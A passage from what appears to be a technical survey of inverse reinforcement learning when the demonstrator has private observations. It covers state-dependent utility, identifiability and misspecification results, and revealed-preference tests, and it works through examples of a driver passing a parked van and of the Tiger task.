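| Expected loss from driving on, pedestrian uncertain | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from braking | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from driving on, pedestrian certain | 20 | 4 |
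| Loss from swerving | 10 | 10 |
| Choice when the pedestrian is certain | Swerve | Drive on |

However, swerving distinguishes the two explanations only because its cost is 10 in both. If the learner allows every cost to depend on whether a pedestrian is there, it can choose costs that make the second driver swerve too. To replace a belief b with b′, it multiplies all rewards in the dangerous state by b/b′ and all rewards in the safe state by (1 − b)/(1 − b′). This leaves the product of each probability and reward unchanged. For a change from 10% to 50%, the factors are 0.2 and 1.8. A collision costs 4, as in the table, but swerving costs only 2 when there is a pedestrian and 18 when there is none. Braking costs 0.2 with a pedestrian and 1.8 without, as it might for someone who feels foolish after braking for nothing. This driver makes the same choice as the first driver in every case, including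 when the pedestrian is in plain view.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. They usually measure beliefs through bets, but a farmer who accepts poor odds on a drought may think a drought is likely or may need money more in a dry year. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that, with two states, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences if the utility function is rescaled to match. *Expected Utility in 3D* adds that utility may also depend on the act chosen, which allows infinitely many more representations. It concludes that the standard axioms do not provide a satisfactory behavioural basis for measuring subjective probability.

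How much choices reveal also depends on whether the agent can influence the state. Drèze, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, starts with games against nature, where the agent has no such influence and choices do not identify the agent's probabilities. Choices reveal more under moral hazard, where the agent can affect the state by steps nobody else observes, as a homeowner can by checking the wiring. If the agent's influence is wide enough, choices identify the full set of probabilities the agent can bring about. Otherwise they identify it only partially.

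The ambiguity matters because an IRL system usually passes the inferred reward to a machine that has beliefs of its own. It would hardly matter if the learner only had to predict the same person with the same beliefs. Suppose the true belief is 10% and the true collision cost is 20, but the learner infers a belief of 50% and the rescaled costs. It gives these costs to a car that correctly estimates a 10% chance of a pedestrian. The car's expected cost is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for driving on and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.64 for braking, so it drives on, although under the true costs it should brake.

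Economists have found similar consequences for contracts. Grant and Karni consider a principal who designs an incentive contract using probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's choices but are not the agent's own. The contract may lead the agent to act in a way that is not in the principal's best interest. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes a related problem in insurance. An insurer may correctly describe a customer's present preferences but be wrong about what they will be after new information arrives. The customer may then accept the revised policy but no longer have the incentive to take the care the insurer was counting on.

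Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that behaviour does identify both utilities and beliefs under many models of choice under uncertainty in which people do not maximise expected utility. This doesn't help with a demonstrator modelled as a POMDP agent, because such an agent maximises expected reward.

### Counting the unknowns

When the demonstrator makes a sequence of decisions, the learner may also be unsure what the demonstrator believes each action will do and how much the demonstrator values future rewards. Even a very small problem then has many more unknowns than the recorded behaviour can determine.

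With two visible states and two actions, there are nine unknowns. Four are rewards, one for each combination of state and action. Another four are the demonstrator's subjective probabilities of moving to the first state from each combination, which also determine the probabilities of moving to the second. The ninth is the discount factor. The recorded behaviour gives only two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. In general, with S states and A actions, there are S²A + 1 unknowns and S(A − 1) choice probabilities.

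Private observations make the gap larger. Suppose that at each step the demonstrator receives a signal with two possible values, which affects the rewards but not the next state. The learner now also needs the probability of the signal in each state and four rewards for each value of the signal. This makes 15 unknowns, but there are still only two choice probabilities. A signal that persisted from one step to the next would show up in the order of the actions, as the sounds did in the Tiger task, but a signal that is new at every step does not.

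If the learner knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and there are no private signals, four unknown rewards remain. For softmax choice, the two choice probabilities leave two of the four undetermined, which matches the freedom to add a shaping term with one number for each state. So the shaping ambiguity described earlier is what remains after the learner assumes it knows what the demonstrator sees, believes and expects.

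### Hidden information or a taste for randomness

The two derivations of the softmax rule described earlier are an example of this ambiguity. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to shocks that the agent sees and the analyst does not, while machine learning researchers often attribute it to a reward for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy is. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy bonus equals the average benefit from the unseen shocks. For the driver who brakes on 10% of passes, the entropy is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or about 0.33. With α = 1, this value could be either how much the driver enjoys being unpredictable on an average pass or how much the driver gains on average from the shocks that accompany the chosen actions, and no record of the passes can distinguish the two.

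The two explanations predict different behaviour if the driver loses the private information, for example in fog. A driver with a taste for randomness would still brake on 10% of passes, while one who had been responding to shocks would drive on every time, because driving on is better by 2.2 units on average. Neither prediction fits the driver in the worked example, who would brake every time on losing sight of the space behind the van. The economists' shocks don't represent a danger that braking would avoid.

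Rawat and Rust also mention a model by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which people choose how much to find out about their options before deciding. The model uses entropy to measure the effort of gathering information, and the best plan again produces softmax choice probabilities. The same formula can therefore describe someone who has private information or someone who decided that more information was not worth the effort. The model covers a single choice, and extending it to repeated choices would require keeping track of what the person has learned.

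### When the demonstrator's rationality is also unknown

So far the demonstrator has been rational or has followed a known softmax rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the policy completely and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

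Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, if a machine cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

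The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They show that at least three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless of the reward.
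- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

A short program can recover the policy from any correct pair of planner and reward by applying the planner to the reward, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. A few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so those pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so a driver who hates collisions and plans well is about as simple as one who loves collisions and always does the opposite of what would cause them.

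The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language in which basic operations such as changing a sign are short. They conjecture, with several arguments but no proof, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so a particular account contains choices that the policy does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts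 as approximately rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

Private observations pose a different problem from an unknown planner, because the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows that the demonstrator is fully rational. A record of what the demonstrator saw could remove much of this ambiguity. It would not help with an unknown planner, since Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what the person would do in every state. Knowing that the demonstrator is rational also rules out some explanations. For example, a rational driver who sees the pedestrian, loves collisions and gains nothing else from braking would not brake.

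But simplicity is no more reliable a guide to private observations. Explaining the braking at the van by a dislike of braking takes one number, −2.2. The true explanation needs the frequency of pedestrians and the penalties for braking and for a collision. Both fit the record equally well, so a learner that preferred fewer numbers would choose the wrong one.

### Errors in the model of behaviour

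Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far the real relation between the demonstrator's rewards and behaviour can differ from the learner's model of it before the learner infers the wrong reward.

How much error a behavioural model tolerates depends on what the reward is for. If the learner only needs a reward function with the right optimal policies, the softmax model tolerates many errors, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner needs the right ranking of all policies, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value of α. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in either case.

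The condition for getting the optimal policies right explains why the inferred reward led the blind car to choose the wrong action when a pedestrian was behind the van on between 5% and 50% of passes. In that range, the driver most often drives on, which is not the best action for a car that cannot see behind the van.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measure how large the errors can be. Their distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that if the learner has the transition probabilities or the discount factor even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The result for the discount factor requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.

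A tiny error in the transition probabilities can matter a great deal. Suppose the learner thinks an action leads to each of two outcomes with probability 0.5. Rewards of 1,000 for one outcome and −1,000 for the other then average zero, so the learner cannot distinguish them from no reward at all. If the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the average is 20, which may outweigh everything else in the problem.

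These are worst cases, and a learner may avoid them by ruling out such extreme rewards, as long as the true reward remains among its candidates. Skalse and Abate also prove that the softmax model cannot guarantee a small error when the observed policy is slightly inaccurate, but the proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which they note are unlikely in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models led to smaller errors.

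A missing observation usually causes a large error in the learner's transition probabilities. A learner that knows how common pedestrians are would assign a probability of 0.1 to a collision if the driver continues. For the driver, who can see behind the van, the probability is either 0 or 1.

### When the reward is known but the beliefs are not

Knowing an agent's reward is not always enough to predict what it will do in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees an AI system's decisions, their outcomes and the utility the system receives. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer does not know the system's other beliefs about how the world works.

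In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on factors that nobody records. In the original environment, treatment 0 has a good outcome for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level.

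Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that agree on everything the observer has seen, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. Working through their equations gives different success rates for patients on the second drug:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

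An AI with the first set of beliefs would choose treatment 1, while an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The observer can't tell which beliefs the AI has, and more data from the original environment would not help.

The data do limit how strongly the AI can prefer either treatment. Without data, the difference in success rates, treatment 1 minus treatment 0, could be anywhere between −1 and 1. The observations narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still includes zero, so the observer cannot tell which treatment is better.

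If the observer does not know the AI's utility function either, and assumes nothing about how it relates to the measured outcome, the full range from −1 to 1 is possible again. If at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the hospital's measure are also good by the AI's own, the range narrows a little, to between −0.64 and 0.82. The problem of private observations is closer to this version, where the utility function is unknown, because the learner starts without the reward.

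### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Some predictions are the same under every explanation that fits the recorded behaviour, so the learner can make them without knowing which explanation is correct. The simplest is that behaviour will stay the same if circumstances do. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who find that some predictions about changed circumstances are also robust and see their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

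The medical example illustrates such a prediction if we change the numbers. Suppose that 90% of patients in the original environment already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces, whichever treatment they get. Under treatment 1, 80% of all patients have this blood pressure and a good outcome, compared with 20% under treatment 0. The observer doesn't know how the other 10% would respond to the treatments after taking the drug. In the worst case for treatment 1, they would all do badly on it and well on treatment 0. The success rates would then be 80% and 30%, so an AI that maximises success will not choose treatment 0, whatever its other beliefs.

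Bellot and colleagues prove the general condition for ruling out a decision in this way. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the original environment, and data from several environments also help. But if the observer knows that the environment has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any decision.

In the driver's case, the learner can sometimes predict the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose a fault in the brakes makes braking more uncomfortable and adds 1 to its penalty. If the only ambiguity were a shaping term, all the equivalent rewards would imply the same drop in braking, from 10% of passes to about 4%. Once hidden states are possible, that figure is unreliable. A driver who brakes for pedestrians would still brake on 10% of passes, because a penalty of 2 is still far smaller than the penalty for a collision. A driver with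 only a slight reason to brake would stop braking altogether. Under every explanation, however, the driver brakes no more often than before, provided the fault does not change what happens behind the van.

The learner can also put bounds on how much a change in the hidden circumstances will affect behaviour. If road works alter what is behind the van on at most 5% of passes, and the driver responds to each situation as before, the driver will brake on between 5% and 15% of passes. This holds for any reward function and any private observation. The bounds are less useful for large changes. The new school in the earlier example raises the share of passes with a pedestrian from 10% to 30%, so the same reasoning shows only that the driver will brake on between 0% and 30% of passes.

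## Extra assumptions that narrow the answer

Many explanations fit the same behaviour, so to narrow them down a learner has to either assume something about what the demonstrator sees, believes or wants, or collect a different kind of data.

In the example of the driver at the parked van, the blind car should brake only if the collision penalty is more than 10 times the braking penalty, so the ratio of these penalties matters most.

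### Beliefs that match true frequencies

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs match the true frequencies. On the passes where such a driver thinks there is a 30% chance of a pedestrian, there is one 30% of the time. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2014) makes this its central assumption. The learner doesn't need to know what the driver saw, only that the driver drew the right conclusions from it. The assumption also removes the earlier trade-off between beliefs and stakes. If the true frequency is 10%, a driver who cannot see behind the van must put the chance of a pedestrian at 10%, not 50%.

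Suppose the learner knows that a pedestrian is there on 10% of passes and how often the driver brakes, but not what the driver sees. The driver's belief can vary from pass to pass, but it must average 10%. A driver who maximises expected reward brakes only when the believed chance of a pedestrian, multiplied by the ratio, is at least 1. If the driver brakes on half of all passes, the chance of a pedestrian on those passes is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%, even if every pedestrian appears on one of them. The ratio must therefore be at least 5, whatever the driver saw.

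| Share of passes on which the driver brakes | Lowest ratio that fits | Highest ratio that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 |
| 10% | 1 | No limit |
| 27% | 2.7 | No limit |
| 50% | 5 | No limit |

If the driver brakes on 10% of passes, any ratio of 1 or more fits, because a driver who sees everything would brake on exactly the passes with a pedestrian. At a ratio below 1, the driver wouldn't brake even for a pedestrian in plain view. If the driver brakes on only 5% of passes, the driver must have driven on in at least half of the passes with a pedestrian. The average chance of a pedestrian on the passes without braking was therefore at least 0.05/0.95, or 1 in 19, so the ratio can be no higher than 19.

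These limits fail if the driver's beliefs are wrong. A nervous driver who feels sure that a pedestrian is there on half of all passes would brake on half of them, even if a collision were only slightly worse than braking. The learner would infer a ratio of 5 or more when the true ratio might be 1.1.

### No improving action switches

The learner can do better if it finds out afterwards what was behind the van, for example from a camera on a nearby roof. Suppose the driver brakes on 90% of the passes with a pedestrian and on 20% of those without one.

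| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian | All passes | Chance of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 9% | 18% | 27% | 1/3 |
| Driver drives on | 1% | 72% | 73% | 1/73 |

If the driver had driven on every time he braked, he would have avoided the braking penalty on 27% of passes but collided on 9%. If he was choosing well, this switch would not have been an improvement, so the ratio is at least 27/9, or 3. Braking every time he drove on would have added the braking penalty on 73% of passes and prevented a collision on 1%, so the ratio is at most 73. The braking frequency alone would have given only the lower limit of 2.7.

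This is the "no improving action switches" condition. For every action a that the demonstrator uses, and every alternative a′,

Σ P(a, h) R(a, h) ≥ Σ P(a, h) R(a′, h)

The sums run over the hidden states h, and P(a, h) is the share of all passes with that action and that hidden state. Caplin and Martin show that a driver's behaviour is consistent with updating beliefs by Bayes' theorem and maximising expected reward if and only if the driver could not gain by such a wholesale switch. The condition is sufficient because, when it holds, the learner can imagine a driver whose only information is an advisor saying "brake" or "drive on" with the frequencies in the table. Following the advice would be optimal, so at least one kind of private information explains the behaviour.

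The driver may have had finer information than the table shows. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, call the figures in the last column revealed posteriors. Each is an average of the beliefs the driver held when taking that action. If the 1/3 is an average of passes at 1/2 and passes at 1/4, the ratio must be at least 4, because the driver braked at a belief of 1/4. The learner sees only the average, so it can conclude only that the ratio is at least 3. Caplin and Dean also prove that the driver's true information must be at least as informative as the revealed posteriors, so the table sets a minimum on how much the driver saw.

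The range from 3 to 73 does not determine whether the blind car should brake, and more data of this kind would not help. The overall frequency of pedestrians, 10%, is a weighted average of their frequencies when the driver brakes and when he drives on, so it always lies between the two. The critical ratio of 10 therefore always lies inside the range. Such data could settle the question only if the driver always braked or never braked.

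Experimental data also show that the better informed people are, the less their choices reveal about how they would trade one mistake against another. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which people saw 100 coloured balls and guessed whether 49 or 51 of them were red. Both were equally likely, and both correct guesses earned the same prize. With the smallest prize, people guessed 49 correctly on 37% of trials and wrongly on 20%, and guessed 51 correctly on 30% and wrongly on 13%. These choices satisfy the condition. A learner that did not know the prizes could infer from these choices that the prize for a correct 51 was between 0.43 and 1.85 times the prize for a correct 49. With the largest prize, people guessed right more often, and the range widens to between 0.31 and 2.79.

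The condition also assumes that the driver always does what he intends. The upper limit of 73 depends on the 1% of passes on which he kept going despite a pedestrian. If he meant to brake on some of those passes but reacted too late, they give no information about the penalty for a collision, and the true ratio could be higher.

### A known observation model

Without the roof camera, the learner could instead assume how well the driver sees. Suppose it assumes that the driver notices movement on 90% of passes with a pedestrian and, because of reflections in the van's windows, on 20% of passes without one. The driver then notices movement on 27% of all passes. If the driver also brakes on 27% of passes, the only optimal rule that fits is to brake whenever the driver notices movement, and the ratio is again between 3 and 73.

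But a driver with worse eyesight, who notices 45% of the pedestrians and sees false movement on 25% of the other passes, would also brake on 27% of passes, and the ratio would then be between 6 and about 13. If the driver has the better eyesight but the learner assumes the worse, the learner would rule out a true ratio of 50 and could not detect the mistake from the braking frequency. Even Choi and Kim's learner, which also has the individual signals, needs the right observation model to work out the demonstrator's beliefs.

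An observation model measured in one setting may also be wrong in another, because people look harder when more is at stake. In the experiment with the balls, a correct guess earned a 5% to 95% chance of winning a fixed sum. People were right on 67% of trials with the smallest prize and 75% with the largest. Caplin and colleagues test a model in which people have a fixed set of ways to learn and pick the best one for the task. The results do not fit this model. People playing for the smallest prize would have earned more by using the attention they showed for the next prize up, so they cannot have been at a fixed limit already.

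Caplin and colleagues also found evidence against a fixed limit in a task where people judged which shape appeared most often, at all four levels of difficulty. They found no strong evidence against one in a task on judging angles, perhaps because extra effort does little to improve such judgements. So an eyesight test on a quiet road may be a good guide to only some of what a driver sees on a dangerous one.

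### The outcome test and causal graphs

A learner may first want to know whether the driver had any private information. The outcome test checks whether the driver's actions predict later events that they did not cause, after accounting for the visible state. Actions that respond to private information predict such events, while actions that come from taste alone do not.

If the driver braked because he likes braking, a pedestrian would appear after 10% of the passes with braking and 10% of the others. In the table above, the figures are 33% and 1.4%. In a sample of 100 passes with these proportions, nine of the ten pedestrians appear on the 27 passes with braking. If braking had nothing to do with pedestrians, the chance of at least nine appearing on those passes would be about 1 in 50,000.

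Collisions would be the wrong event to look at, because braking prevents them. A driver who always saw the pedestrian would have no collisions whether he braked or drove on, so the learner would find no difference. Pedestrians can also mislead the learner if they step out because the car has slowed down, since braking from taste would then predict pedestrians too. Something else may also affect both braking and the presence of pedestrians. A parent might drive more cautiously on school days, when more children are about, without seeing any of them. Comparing school days only with other school days would deal with this, if the record includes the date.

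Finding no difference does not show that the driver lacked information. He may have been responding to something the learner didn't check, such as a dog or a patch of oil, or he may have seen the pedestrian and not cared. Economists can apply similar tests to exporters and to bidders in auctions.

The learner needs to know which events the action could have caused and what else might affect both the action and those events. It can represent this in a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In the earlier example of the highway filmed by a drone, arrows run from the front driver's foot on the brake to the unrecorded tail light, from the tail light to the driver behind, and from the foot to the front car's speed. The driver behind does not influence that speed, so the learner can use the slowing of the front car a moment later as evidence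 that the light was on.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan et al., 2023) uses graphs to find conditions under which a learner can perform as well as the demonstrator even though the two see different things. In the van example, the learner cannot match the demonstrator, because nothing the blind car sees shows whether a pedestrian is there.

The arrows in the graph are also assumptions. If the front driver taps the brake so lightly that the light comes on but the car barely slows, the learner will again mistake the response of the driver behind for a preference. The same mistake occurs if the graph is missing an arrow, such as one from a horn that the drone cannot hear.

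### A known reward

If the learner knows the reward, it can use behaviour to infer what the demonstrator believes. For example, if a driver known to have a ratio of 20 brakes, the driver must think the chance of a pedestrian is at least 5%. Games are a good place to try this because their rules define winning.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, apply the idea to professional tennis players, who can serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The researchers assume that the server wants to win. From point-by-point records, they estimate the actual odds that a serve in each direction lands in and that the server then wins the rally. These odds depend on the score and the directions of the two previous first serves, which makes 324 situations. Leaving the odds and the serving strategy unrestricted would take 4,536 parameters for each pair of players,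 so they use a model with 44. They then ask what odds a server would have to believe for the observed serves to be the best choice.

The inferred odds depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. If the server plans for the whole service game, the inferred odds are more pessimistic than the actual ones, and Anderson and colleagues nearly always reject this model. The model in which the server thinks only about the current point usually fits best. A learner that knew the reward but assumed the wrong planning horizon would therefore infer the wrong beliefs.

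The study is also evidence against rational expectations, even among well-practised experts with strong incentives. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' poor choices mainly to wrong beliefs about their own and the receiver's strengths, not to an inability to optimise. They calculate that the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic did not adapt.

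Private observations could inflate such a figure. The estimated odds do not depend on where the receiver is standing. If a server aims left mainly when the receiver is leaning right, serves to the left will win often because they were well timed. Serving left more often would then win fewer points than estimated, and some of what looks like a wrong belief would be due to information missing from the record.

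### An action whose reward is known in every state

A weaker assumption is that the learner knows the reward of just one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this an anchor action. With known transition probabilities and a known discount factor, it supplies exactly the one number per state that the shaping ambiguity leaves open. The calculation has three steps:

- The relative frequency of two actions in a state gives the difference between their long-run values Q.
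- The anchor's known reward and observed frequency give its own Q in every state, and adding the differences gives Q for all the other actions.
- Subtracting the discounted value of what follows each action leaves its immediate reward.

Rawat and Rust describe an application by Lee and colleagues (2026), who study people who read or watch serials one episode at a time. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving to zero because someone who stops gets nothing further from the serial. This lets them separate enjoyment of the present episode from the wish to find out what happens next. Rawat and Rust also report a result by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that replaces the anchor action with a policy. The learner only needs to know some policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state, and does not need to know the reward of any single action.

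A wrong anchor does not affect the fit. In the first worked example, the learner set the reward for driving on to zero, which was wrong for a blind car, and still fitted the braking frequency perfectly. A similar mistake could happen with the serials. If a viewer knows that a friend is coming over, leaving is worth more than usual that evening. A learner that always sets the value of leaving to zero would infer that the episode was dull.

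### The same rewards in different circumstances

The learner can also watch the demonstrator in two environments with the same rewards but different consequences for actions, instead of assuming one of the rewards. Suppose 90% of drivers take a slip road that leads to a motorway. With α = 1, the slip road's long-run value exceeds the ordinary road's by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Then the motorway closes, both roads lead to the same junction, and only 30% of drivers take the slip road. The difference is now ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.8. Since the future is the same either way, drivers must slightly prefer the ordinary road itself, and access to the motorway was worth about 2.2 + 0.8 = 3.

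Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this for softmax choice. If an agent acts in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" means that no two ways of valuing the states, other than constant ones, could have the same effect on choices in both environments. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the reward. Observing the agent under two different discount factors can also determine the reward up to a constant.

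A deadline can take the place of a second environment. A demonstrator with one step left chooses differently from one with ten, because there is less future to consider. Cao and colleagues show that these differences identify the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the learner knows the reward given at the deadline, and the available actions lead to varied enough paths.

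Their learner sees the state that the agent acts on. If, on the day the motorway closed, drivers heard on the radio that the slip road had flooded, the learner would wrongly conclude that they had always disliked the slip road. Such a problem can sometimes be detected because no single reward fits both environments, but this check can be weak. With S states and two actions, two environments give 2S choice probabilities, and the reward has 2S − 1 unknowns up to a constant, which leaves only one number for the check.

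A learner that can choose the environments can narrow the answer further. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities and then watch an agent that acts optimally. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states, with many pairs in one experiment. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent takes the gamble at some odds and refuses it at others, the reward of that state lies between the expected rewards of those two gambles, and each further experiment halves this range for all the states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 experiments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The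 method leaves only the scale of the reward and an added constant undetermined.

Most experimenters have less control. They may be able to build walls in a maze but not move an animal from one corner to another. For this case, the paper proposes choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, and proves that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best single-maze method was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

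The gambles would also work for the driver. On a test track, an experimenter could take away the driver's private information by blocking his view with a screen, then tell him how often a dummy steps out from behind it. If he brakes when the frequency is 10% and drives on when it is 4%, the ratio is between 10 and 25. If he also brakes at 6%, it is between about 17 and 25. This range is enough to show that the blind car should brake, something we could never learn by watching the driver respond to what he saw behind the van.

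Thick fog would have a similar effect on an ordinary road. Both methods assume that the rewards stay the same, but sudden braking in fog may be more dangerous because of the cars behind, and a driver may mind hitting a dummy less than hitting a person.

### Stopping problems with unseen observations

Often the learner can't take away the demonstrator's information and doesn't know how good it is. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for stopping problems, in which an agent makes noisy observations, incurring a penalty for each, until it decides to stop and act. The Tiger task is an example if it ends when the agent opens a door. Their learner knows where the tiger was and which door the agent opened, but not what the agent heard or how reliable the sounds were.

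*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the problem to a single decision by treating all the sounds the agent hears before it stops as one signal. This works because the agent's final belief is the same whether it updates after each sound or all at once. The "no improving action switches" condition then applies to the choice of door. A second condition, from Caplin and Dean, applies to how long the agent listens. It requires several environments with different rewards for the final choice but the same costs of gathering information.

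The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", requires that reassigning attention among problems could not raise the total expected prize. In Caplin and Dean's example, a person chooses between two options, and each is the right one half the time. In one problem, the prize for choosing correctly is 10 when the first option is right and 20 when the second is, and the person is right two thirds of the time. In another, both prizes are 10, and the person is right three quarters of the time. The total expected prize is 17.5, but swapping the amounts of attention between the two problems would have raised it to about 17.9 for the same overall effort. No cost of attention can explain this pattern, so the person is not choosing attention optimally.

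Suppose there are two versions of the Tiger task without discounting, in which each sound lowers the agent's reward by 1 and is right 85% of the time. In the first, the agent listens until one side is two sounds ahead, as before, which takes 2.7 sounds on average and leads it to the safe door 97% of the time. In the second, it listens once and chooses the safe door 85% of the time. Suppose also that the learner knows the average number of sounds in each version, but not the difference in reward between the safe door and the tiger's door. In the first version, the extra 12 percentage points of accuracy were worth about 1.7 more sounds to the agent, so the difference in reward is at least 14. In the second version, the same gain was not worth the extra sounds, so the difference is at most 14. Without the number of sounds, the learner could conclude only that the difference is at least as large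 in the first version as in the second.

When the learner knows the average number of observations, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also pick a single estimate of the costs of a wrong decision, with up to 95% accuracy. In general, though, their method returns the whole set of costs that fit the behaviour, and each additional environment makes the set smaller.

The same reasoning applies to searches. Suppose someone looking for lost keys checks the house three times and the garden once on average in dry weather, and the house twice and the garden three times in another season. If each house check costs 1 and each garden check costs c, the dry-weather pattern has the lower total cost only if 3 + c is at most 2 + 3c, so c is at least 0.5 in dry weather. Likewise, c is at most 0.5 in the other season. The learner does not need to know the search order.

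Krishnamurthy points out several limits. With only one environment, some cost of information always satisfies the second condition. A constant reward with free information satisfies both conditions, so the learner must require that they hold by some margin. If the learner knows neither the rewards nor the cost of information, many combinations pass, and the learner can infer little from the test. The learner also compares the agent's strategy only with the strategies it used in the other environments, so it could miss a better one that the agent never tried.

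In the stopping version, each observation must also be equally reliable in every environment. The ball experiment suggests that people may not meet this condition. Someone who concentrates harder when the tiger is more dangerous learns more from each sound, so the number of sounds reflects only part of the effort behind their accuracy.

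## Algorithms for demonstrators with limited sensors, tested in simulation

Choi and Kim wrote two groups of algorithms for demonstrators whose sensors are limited in ways the learner knows. The first group starts from a complete description of the demonstrator's policy, and the second from recorded episodes. In both, the learner knows the transition probabilities, the observation model, the demonstrator's starting belief and the rest of the POMDP except the reward function.

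### Starting from a finite state controller

A finite state controller is a flow chart for acting under uncertainty. Each node specifies an action, and the signal that follows determines the next node. The agent doesn't need to calculate a belief, because its current node serves as its memory. In the Tiger task, an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors. The best controller for this task has five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door. Choi and Kim have in mind systems such as dialogue programs, whose designers may have written the policy by hand without specifying a reward.

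The learner looks for rewards under which no alternative beats this controller. The long-run value of any fixed controller is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a particular action in a particular state. Requiring the controller to do at least as well as a given alternative therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a computer can handle thousands of these quickly. But a POMDP has infinitely many alternative policies, so the learner has to pick a finite list.

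Choi and Kim compare three ways of making the list. The simplest includes every one-step departure from the controller at each node, by taking another action or by moving to different nodes after the signals. With N nodes, A actions and Z signals, this gives N × A × N^Z alternatives. The second uses a dynamic programming theorem, by which adding new nodes of this kind to a controller that is not optimal improves it for at least one belief. The learner can then build the A × N^Z possible new nodes once, instead of once for every existing node. The third uses the witness theorem of Kaelbling and colleagues, by which the learner only needs to change where the controller goes after one signal at a time. If the controller already uses every action, this takes at most N² × Z new nodes.

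| Task | Nodes | Signals | One-step departures | Dynamic programming | Witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5 | 2 | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| Corridor of four squares | 3 | 2 | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| Grid of 25 squares | 2 | 9 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
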